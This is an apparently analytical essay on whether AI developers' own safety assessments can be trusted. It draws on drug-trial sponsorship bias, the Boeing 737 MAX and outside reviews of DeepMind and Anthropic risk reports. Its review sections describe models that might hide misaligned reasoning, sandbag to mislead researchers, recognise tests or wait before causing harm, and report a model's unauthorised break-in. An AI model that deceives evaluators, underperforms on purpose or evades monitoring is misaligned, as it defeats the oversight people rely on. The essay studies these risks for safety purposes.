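In a simplified case, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe and will approve it at 99%. The developer publishes every result and can test in small steps at no cost. It will keep testing until the evaluator's confidence reaches 99%, then stop, because another test could only take the approval away. Every safe model eventually gets through, and so do about 9% of the unsafe ones. Exactly 1% of the approved models are unsafe.

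The standard allowed that 1%, so the evaluator hasn't been fooled, but it gets no more safety than it required. If it raised the standard to 99.9%, only about 0.9% of unsafe models would get through. The strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on the standard, which the developer itself sets for most frontier models. In a 2014 draft, Henry and Ottaviani also let the company withhold results strategically, which leaves the evaluator worse off.

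Henry and Ottaviani also offer an argument for trusting the developer. They found that when research is costly enough, society does best to give the informer, here the developer, authority over the decision. This makes sense because an evaluator who doesn't pay for the research may ask for more of it than it is worth, and a company facing such demands may give up on a good product.

That is a reasonable case for letting a company decide about a new feature in a word processor, but a much weaker one for an irreversible release. When the possible loss is a thousand times the benefit, even months of further testing can be worthwhile. The result also concerns the combined payoff of the informer and the evaluator, so it applies to AI only if someone in the process gives full weight to the harm to everyone else.

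### Industry-funded drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how much a sponsor's interest affects research findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funder. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% and 67% of the sponsored studies would be.

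The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and they were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. A reviewer who checked only that a sponsored study followed good practice would have missed the bias.

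Part of the gap could have an innocent cause, since companies may choose to test the more promising products, but that wouldn't explain why their conclusions fit their results less well. A more serious limitation for AI is that a developer's safety evidence is mostly about harms, while the clear findings here are about benefits. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and the estimate was too imprecise (a ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93) to show much.

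Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, explains how the bias arises. Companies spend roughly 70–75% of their clinical trial budgets on contractors rather than on grants to independent researchers, so a sponsor usually controls the trial it pays for. It can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a favourable dose, select the patients most likely to respond, or run a trial too short for problems to appear. Sismondo also describes outright misconduct, but most of the methods listed don't require it. Frontier AI developers have at least as much control, because their own staff usually design, run, analyse and write up the safety tests.

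The clearest evidence on selective publication comes from antidepressants. American law requires a company seeking approval for a drug to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so researchers can compare the full set with the trials published in journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did this for 30 trials of four newer drugs and compared the results with their earlier work on 74 trials of 12 older ones. They counted a trial as transparent if the company published it and the article agreed with the FDA's conclusion.

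For the newer drugs, all 15 positive trials met this standard, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones did. Companies had conducted seven trials of one drug, vilazodone, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals, so a doctor who read the journals would have seen none of the five negative results.

Turner and colleagues also found that reporting had improved. Only 11% of negative trials of the older drugs had met the standard, compared with 47% for the newer ones. Journals had overstated the older drugs' effect by 0.10 on a standard scale. They overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05, against a true average of about 0.24. Between the two periods, journals and lawmakers had begun to require companies to register trials and report their results. The study covers few drugs and can't prove that these rules caused the change, but it is evidence that the bias can change.

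More openness about methods doesn't necessarily remove the effect of a developer's incentives on its evidence. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with a full public protocol were no less likely to have favourable results (90%) than trials without one (84%). These were the most cited trials, and people cite successful trials more, so the percentages overstate how often sponsored trials succeed in general.

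### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a closer parallel to a company that certifies its own product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that Boeing's designs meet FAA rules. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down, until the pilots lost control.

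Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, which led it to cut costs and protect its schedule, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report on an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, which would have brought more FAA scrutiny. In 2013, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of another function to avoid tougher certification and effects on pilot training. In 2016, an employee with the same authority raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not pass those concerns on to the FAA.

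In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about the result, and no rule required it to.

One party's staff wrote the committee's report, but an independent audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general supports its central point. The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the system did not ensure that the authorised employees were independent enough.

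A single disaster can't show how often this kind of arrangement fails. The inspector general notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and the agency relied on manufacturers' employees for much of that time. The FAA also made its own mistakes, and its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts.

The case still counts against premise C. Boeing had more outside supervision than most AI developers do, and its product was much better understood. The FAA could also ground every 737 MAX, as it did three days after the second crash, whereas nobody can stop every copy of a model from being used once its weights are published.

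### Whether expertise makes up for bias

Defenders of the present arrangement can correctly reply that developers know their systems best. An outsider with a few weeks and limited access may run worse tests, which provide weaker evidence even if the tester is impartial.

Suppose an outsider's test passes 90% of safe models and 15% of unsafe ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 6, compared with 19 for the developer's test in the earlier example. If the developer turns one failure in five into a reported pass, its ratio drops to 4 and the outsider's test is more informative. If the developer turns only one failure in twenty into a pass, its ratio is almost 10 and its own test is more informative. The two tests are equally informative when the developer turns about one failure in nine into a pass.

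Expertise helps most when readers have good reason to think that the developer rarely discounts failed tests. But expertise also makes it harder to estimate how often this happens, because the better a developer understands its model compared with everyone else, the harder it is for anyone to dispute its explanation of why a failed test didn't count. Expertise is a strong reason to have developers produce the evidence, but a much weaker reason to let them alone select and interpret it.

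### Liability, reputation and customers

The other common reply is that a company has a selfish reason to find problems before it releases a model, because if the model is dangerous, victims will sue, customers will leave and the share price will fall. This incentive works fairly well for ordinary harms. A developer whose model often deletes customers' files will hear about it within days and lose business until it fixes the problem.

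Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a release would earn Anthropic $10 billion and bring everyone, including Anthropic, a total benefit of $50 billion, but might cause a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. Counting everyone's losses, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $965 billion, the release is profitable for them at any probability below about 1%. They would therefore expect to profit from a release with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, which is five times the acceptable level.

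Boeing also had a great deal to lose, but the risk did not lead it to disclose the simulator result. The 737 MAX was its best-selling jet, and by September 2020 it had been grounded for 18 months.

Reputation also works poorly for rare disasters, because customers learn very little about the risk until one happens. If each release carries a 0.01% chance of catastrophe from a careful developer and a 0.1% chance from a careless one, then after 20 releases the careful developer has a 99.8% chance of a clean record and the careless one 98%. Customers who judged by the record could barely tell them apart. If the careless developer was also faster and cheaper, it would probably win more business.

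Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control. Such decisions are evidence that money doesn't determine everything a developer does. But a company can announce these decisions and get credit for them. Concern for its reputation gives it less reason to pay for work that outsiders wouldn't notice was missing, such as one more search through old transcripts.

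A model can also harm people who aren't the developer's customers. A hospital will complain if a model misreads its patients' records, but it has no particular reason to notice that the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. The people harmed by that weapon may never have bought anything from the developer, in which case they can't take their business elsewhere. Compensation can't help them if they die, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to award it.

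If a model killed everyone, the developer's staff and their families would die too, and no limit on liability would protect them. This gives staff a strong reason to be careful, and many of them evidently feel it. But someone moved only by self-interest would consider one life, or a few, rather than the eight billion that the public has to consider. Optimism can also weaken the motive, since someone who expects to become very rich from a release has reason to hope that a worrying result came from a fault in the test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on the developer's readiness to withhold it after a warning sign, or on a rule that forces the developer to do so. The incentives that shape the developer's evidence also affect its readiness to withhold the model.

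## What later checks found in developers' own safety assessments

Readers have reason to suspect that a developer's incentives bias its safety evidence in its favour, but finding out how much requires checking a finished assessment for mistakes. Outsiders have done this for a safety case from Google DeepMind and several reports from Anthropic. Anthropic has also found serious mistakes of its own.

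So far, developers' safety assessments have failed later checks much more often because of weak arguments than because of wrong conclusions. An assessment can fail even if its conclusion happens to be right, because its argument doesn't establish that conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This spared the company from having to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been much harder. The argument had two steps:

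1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as who oversees it.
2. In tests on stand-in tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The tests are relevant only to step 2. Step 1 rests largely on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same rare skill to do so.

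*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They worked almost entirely from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers challenged step 1 with two examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, losing over $460 million. In each case, one bad change went through a privileged system, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it even though it involved no stealth.

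The safety case relied on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute that. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and Google DeepMind could reply that sabotage is harder because a saboteur has to hide a motive. But a model trying to do damage could make the same sort of change that caused these accidents, and it might well look like a mistake.

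The reviewers also had trouble working out what the case covered. It did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included the tools and memory that a working system would have. It applied to internal deployment, which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. It also gave no conditions under which it would expire, although the argument relied on the model lacking some abilities that the company was working to improve.

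They could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have been a research exercise, which would make its gaps easier to forgive, but then the public doesn't know what argument the company relied on.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers did not suggest it was. They called Google DeepMind's case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and they could find a counterexample to step 1 only because the company had written that step down. They also commended the company for making its tests public.

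### The pilot report on sabotage

METR had far better access when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage in October 2025, in which Bowman and colleagues had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal review, and sample data from its alignment tests. They could also ask key staff questions.

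The reviewers first asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which their judgement would depend. They then asked for more detail, including how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic's answers to the list remain unpublished.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. The published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic revised its report before the review was published. METR agreed that the risk was very low and accepted Anthropic's conclusion about each of the nine routes to harm that the report considered.

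The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a dangerous motive would probably have shown up in what it wrote. The reviewers thought the model might do a lot of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", as a person might steer a conversation away from an awkward subject without planning to. They considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models, but the possibility slightly lowered their confidence.

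The reviewers also questioned Anthropic's claim that a model would gain little by pretending to be weaker than it was. The company reasoned that a model that seemed weak would be used less and so have fewer chances to cause trouble. The reviewers replied that a model might want to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better chance.

This assessment held up better than any other that outsiders have checked, and the check also improved it. But METR conceded that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

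### Two conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, received a more critical review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 11 version, which the reviewers again saw unredacted. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

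METR's main worry was that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the alignment assessment. It knew of some mild misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new capability.

The reviewers were harsher about automated research. In its February risk report, Anthropic had rated as very low the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating, for several reasons:

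- The survey was too small, and its questions allowed only coarse answers.
- Earlier METR research had found that people answer similar surveys inaccurately.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument was about full automation, and overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

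The miscounted answer was a small and probably innocent mistake, but it favoured the company, and people tend to look less hard for mistakes that favour them. An outsider found it, but ordinary readers had little chance of doing so because they had only Anthropic's summary of the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on non-public material, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

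For both reports, METR reviewed the original and a later version, and recommended that people read the review of the original. This was sensible, because readers can better judge a developer's own assessments from the argument as it stood before an outsider helped correct it.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

By August 2026 the question had shifted from whether Claude could automate research to how much it was speeding research up. Anthropic's public risk report that month described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. That would put it below the threshold in the company's framework, which is twice the pace of progress before AI assistance.

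METR also read a private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR's reviewers calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. They suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

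Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it was misleading because it left out the uncertainty. Similarly, a weather forecaster who thinks there is a 45% chance of rain but announces only that it won't rain will lead people to leave their umbrellas at home.

METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, ending in late October, and held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, which was more than it had expected. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and according to Brinsa the team neither asked for nor received access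 to the unreleased models themselves.

The team compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's private report | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| One indicator in the private report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
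| METR, benchmark index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, benchmark index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

These figures are very uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and not everyone on it agreed with the overall estimate.

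The investigation also shows why the earlier survey was weak evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The team treated this as very loose evidence about how fast the models were improving, and its own estimate was a factor of about 2. Faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up model development by the same amount, since an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

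Anthropic's private estimate and METR's were close, but the public wording differed. Readers could therefore rely on Anthropic's analysts more than on the sentence the company published, whereas Premise C requires that they be able to rely on both.

METR also upheld the overall risk rating, agreeing that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, even though those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, adds that the METR team had not expected to find much acceleration, which, if true, means the team wasn't simply confirming what it already believed.

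### Redactions and vetoes

Outside reviewers usually get access on condition that the developer can remove some of what they write. In October 2025 Anthropic made small redactions to its own report, mostly of technical details about how it trains its models and filters their data. METR judged the redactions reasonable. It asked Anthropic to summarize one redacted point, about how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models, and Anthropic added some detail.

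A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under tighter terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes after feedback from the company but kept all their conclusions.

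An unused veto can still make published reviews less informative, because if Anthropic had vetoed a damning review, the public might never have learned that it existed. If a developer commissions five reviews and blocks the worst two, readers will think better of the developer than they should, even if the three published reviews are accurate.

In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the METR team had found most informative about acceleration. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different view. The team wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

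Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the team's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That risk is real, and an outsider who wants AI development to slow down has reason to care about it. But withholding details for this reason also means that the better the evidence about acceleration is, the less of it the public is likely to see.

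Anthropic had already announced better terms on October 15, although it kept the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. Under the new terms, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access close to an employee's and METR publishes its results. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the company can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. Сизов also reports that the reviewers may say publicly whether they think a redaction is justified, as long as they don't reveal what it hides.

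Those terms remove the danger of a hidden veto, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence themselves. They have to rely on METR instead of Anthropic, and some people don't trust METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic's staff and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

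The reviews are some evidence against the charge, because a reviewer trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to write that the company's evidence was inadequate, or that its models might have crossed a threshold the company had publicly said was out of reach for now. But we can't tell from these reviews what a more independent reviewer with the same access would have found.

### The bioweapon filters

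In the clearest case of a wrong conclusion, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on its models. The case involved no difficult questions about a model's motives. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and according to The Next Web they generated around 133 million exchanges.

Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, explains that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the bioweapons filters' blocking and logging. This may be part of the reason nobody noticed for eleven months, because a lack of reports could mean either that the filter is off or that nobody is making dangerous requests.

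In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It revised that rating in its August report, a change that the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls "a quiet retroactive downgrade" of the earlier verdict. The new rating was still no higher than "low".

It is hard to tell how much danger the gap created. Contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, presumably almost all of them harmless. But if one exchange in ten million had given someone real help with a weapon, there would have been about 13 such exchanges.

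Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, since outsiders had little chance of finding it. METR's reviews of the company would not have caught it because they dealt with sabotage and automated research. Better tests of the filters would also have missed it, because even a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in the laboratory gives no protection on a platform where it isn't running. A much cruder check, such as sending a known forbidden request through every route people use to reach the model, would probably have exposed the problem within days.

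Anthropic made another mistake in its first search for cybersecurity incidents, which missed the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff had relied on a quick AI-led search because there were so many transcripts and they wanted to disclose any incidents soon. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material to share with METR, before the outside reviewers had read any of it.

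### Ratings that survived weak arguments

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in at least four reviews, covering sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage by Opus 4.6, and automated research in February and August. It agreed in the two reviews of Opus 4.6 even though it found important parts of the argument weak.

A run of correct safety ratings is weak evidence that a developer could recognise a dangerous model. Suppose 95% of frontier models pose little risk, and a developer rates every model "low" without examining it. It has about an 81% chance of being right four times in a row, but it would still release the first dangerous model it built. The quality of a developer's arguments is better evidence, because only a sound argument would lead it to rate a dangerous model differently.

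METR's agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings were right. The reviewers used their own judgement, largely on evidence that Anthropic had produced. Nobody can observe the true probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a few months without one would be likely whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

### Evidence from public use

Both reviews of Opus 4.6 relied partly on what happened after its release. This is reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can release it on moderately good evidence, watch what happens and become more confident if nothing goes wrong.

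The same evidence can't justify an irreversible release, because premise A requires sufficient evidence beforehand. If the reviewers had judged Opus 4.6 on its release day, they would have been less confident about sabotage, and on the report's evidence they would probably have rejected the rating for automated research. If Anthropic had been about to publish the model's weights, it would have been relying on an argument that the reviewer it had chosen considered inadequate.

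Some of that later evidence, including METR's tests of the model, didn't depend on a release. A developer could arrange such tests in advance by giving outsiders enough time. It could have obtained the rest, the lack of incidents and of public reports, only by letting large numbers of people use the model.

The first weeks of a release without a noticeable incident are stronger evidence against some dangers than others. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of causing a noticeable incident in those weeks, the absence of one lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to about 1%. But if a dangerous model would wait before causing harm, and so had only a 5% chance of revealing itself in that time, the probability falls only to 1.9%. Public use is therefore good at exposing careless models and abilities that the tests overlooked,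 but poor at exposing models that wait.

An early period without reported incidents is also weaker evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed an incident. Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months, and one of its models broke into another organisation's systems seven months before anyone found out. For much of that time, an observer could honestly have reported no known problems.

### How far the cases generalise

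There are very few of these checks, and they are not a random sample. The four ratings that METR endorsed come from one company and one reviewer, and two of them concern the same model. Even if these four were a random sample and all correct, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong ratings would be about 53%.

Both companies also let outsiders examine their arguments. A developer that refuses any review might be hiding worse assessments, or it might have equally good ones and prefer secrecy. The number of errors found also depends on how hard people look, and where. Google DeepMind's reviewers worked from published papers, so they could find a faulty premise but not a miscounted survey answer or a filter left off by mistake. Their review therefore doesn't show that Google DeepMind makes fewer errors of that kind than Anthropic.

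Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for a pilot exercise in February and March 2026. Except where METR's report notes otherwise, no information important to its conclusions was redacted. But METR was making its own assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the four companies, not checking the safety arguments that a company had used to justify a release.

The cases therefore can't be used to estimate an error rate for the industry. They show only that Anthropic, which publishes long reports, invites criticism and employs many people who worry about catastrophe, still miscounted its own survey, left a major safeguard off for most of a year, and told the public something more definite than it believed in private. Outsiders or the company itself eventually caught all three mistakes, but only after Anthropic had published the rating or statement that each one affected.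 If a model's weights had already been public by then, it would have been too late to reconsider the release.

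## The developer's disposition and the argument from competitors

Anthropic made those mistakes even though many of its staff worry about catastrophe. Its defenders can reply that every company makes mistakes, and that people should judge a developer partly by its character. A careful developer would look hard for bad results, admit them, and stop if they were bad enough. It might therefore be justified in relying on its own evidence when a careless developer would not be.

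This is partly right, because a test result means more from a developer that reports its failures. Good character therefore makes premise C more believable, but it can't make up for the weakness in premise B. In the earlier example, even a pass from a perfectly honest developer left a 0.6% chance that the model was unsafe, because of the limits of the test itself. If the limit on acceptable risk were 0.1%, the developer's honesty would not have been enough to meet it.

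### Signs of a careful developer

A developer's disposition is its settled attitude to risk, its candour, and its readiness to stop when the evidence is bad. A company can have one of these without the others. It might publish every alarming result and release the model anyway, or make cautious decisions so secretly that outsiders couldn't tell.

A developer's attitude to risk is easiest to see in close decisions and in spending. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 is weak evidence that it will accept a little more risk for a better product. OpenAI's spending on monitoring suggests that it will spend more to reduce risk. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting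 something suspicious. This spending is better evidence than a single announcement because OpenAI has to keep paying for the monitoring every day.

The best evidence of a developer's candour is a disclosure that nobody could have forced it to make. Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months, and Google described a training error that made a model's shortcuts harder to see. But Anthropic also said publicly that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold while privately considering a higher figure plausible.

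Readiness to stop is the hardest part of a developer's disposition to observe, because it shows only when the evidence is bad and stopping is expensive. A developer that has never faced that choice hasn't shown whether it would stop. A promise to stop is some evidence, particularly if the developer has set aside the money to keep it and has written down what must change before work resumes.

### Trusting one's own caution

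A developer needs this evidence about itself even though it knows its own intentions, because its belief in its own caution comes from the same judgement that is in question. Executives who are too optimistic about a test result will probably also be too optimistic about how carefully their company reads test results.

Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones believe they are careful. Learning that a developer holds this belief raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to only 54%. The developer can't do much better by examining its motives, because most careless developers would do the same and find nothing wrong.

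Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He was talking about Anthropic (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Such a company could sincerely believe every word of its risk report.

A sceptic could rightly reply that everyone, including a developer's outside reviewers, has to trust their own judgement in the end. But an outsider will make partly different mistakes, so consulting one is more useful than the developer rechecking its own judgement. A developer can also test its judgement against facts it doesn't control, for example by recording a forecast before each evaluation and having someone else score it. The results for Anthropic in 2026 were mixed. METR agreed with several of its risk ratings, but its pre-release audit did not reveal how reckless Mythos 5 could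 be. A developer that took this record seriously would leave a wider margin for error next time.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer were careful and well-meaning, there would still be a problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts if the action looks beneficial. If the action is in fact harmful, and each of N members independently misjudges it with probability p, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

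1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one of them does so is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. To bring the chance for five developers down to 10%, each developer's error rate would have to fall to about 2%.

The group in this example does badly because the member whose error most favours release is the one who acts, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. This happens even though nobody is selfish and nobody's estimates lean towards release on average. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and released a dozen or two in Australia in 1859, when many other people could have introduced them but hadn't.

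The curse is worse when the action is irreversible. If one of five developers wrongly offers a dangerous model from its own servers, the other four may persuade it to withdraw the model, but if it publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, even though the other four correctly refused to release.

The 41% figure depends on the developers' errors being independent, and they probably aren't, because developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the probability would fall back to 10%, although then all five would release the model together. The paper also assumes that the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it. A developer with better safeguards could fairly object that its release differs from a rival's. The paper's analysis fits best where a developer's safeguards make little difference, as with published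 weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards.

Bostrom and colleagues show that group members who know about the curse can reduce it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In their worked example, the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

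A developer's decision matters most when nobody else would have acted. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and each developer clears 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A developer that knows only that it has cleared a model should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1%. If it then learns that four equally competent developers independently studied the same model and refused to clear it, it should raise that estimate to about 99%.

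A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility in this way largely escape the problem. The mathematics is right, but to apply it a developer has to estimate how often its own judgement fails, and an overconfident developer does this badly. Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more broadly. This defence is plausible for much of science and journalism, where people can correct a mistaken initiative, but it is weaker for an irreversible release.

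A group can also reduce the curse by agreeing on who decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), gives the deliberately silly example of a rule that only the tallest member may act. In the example with five developers, even that rule would cut the probability of a wrongful release from 41% to 10%. The other four could still believe that the tallest was mistaken, an approach the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". But the rule does not protect against errors by the member it picks.

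### Costly restraint in 2026

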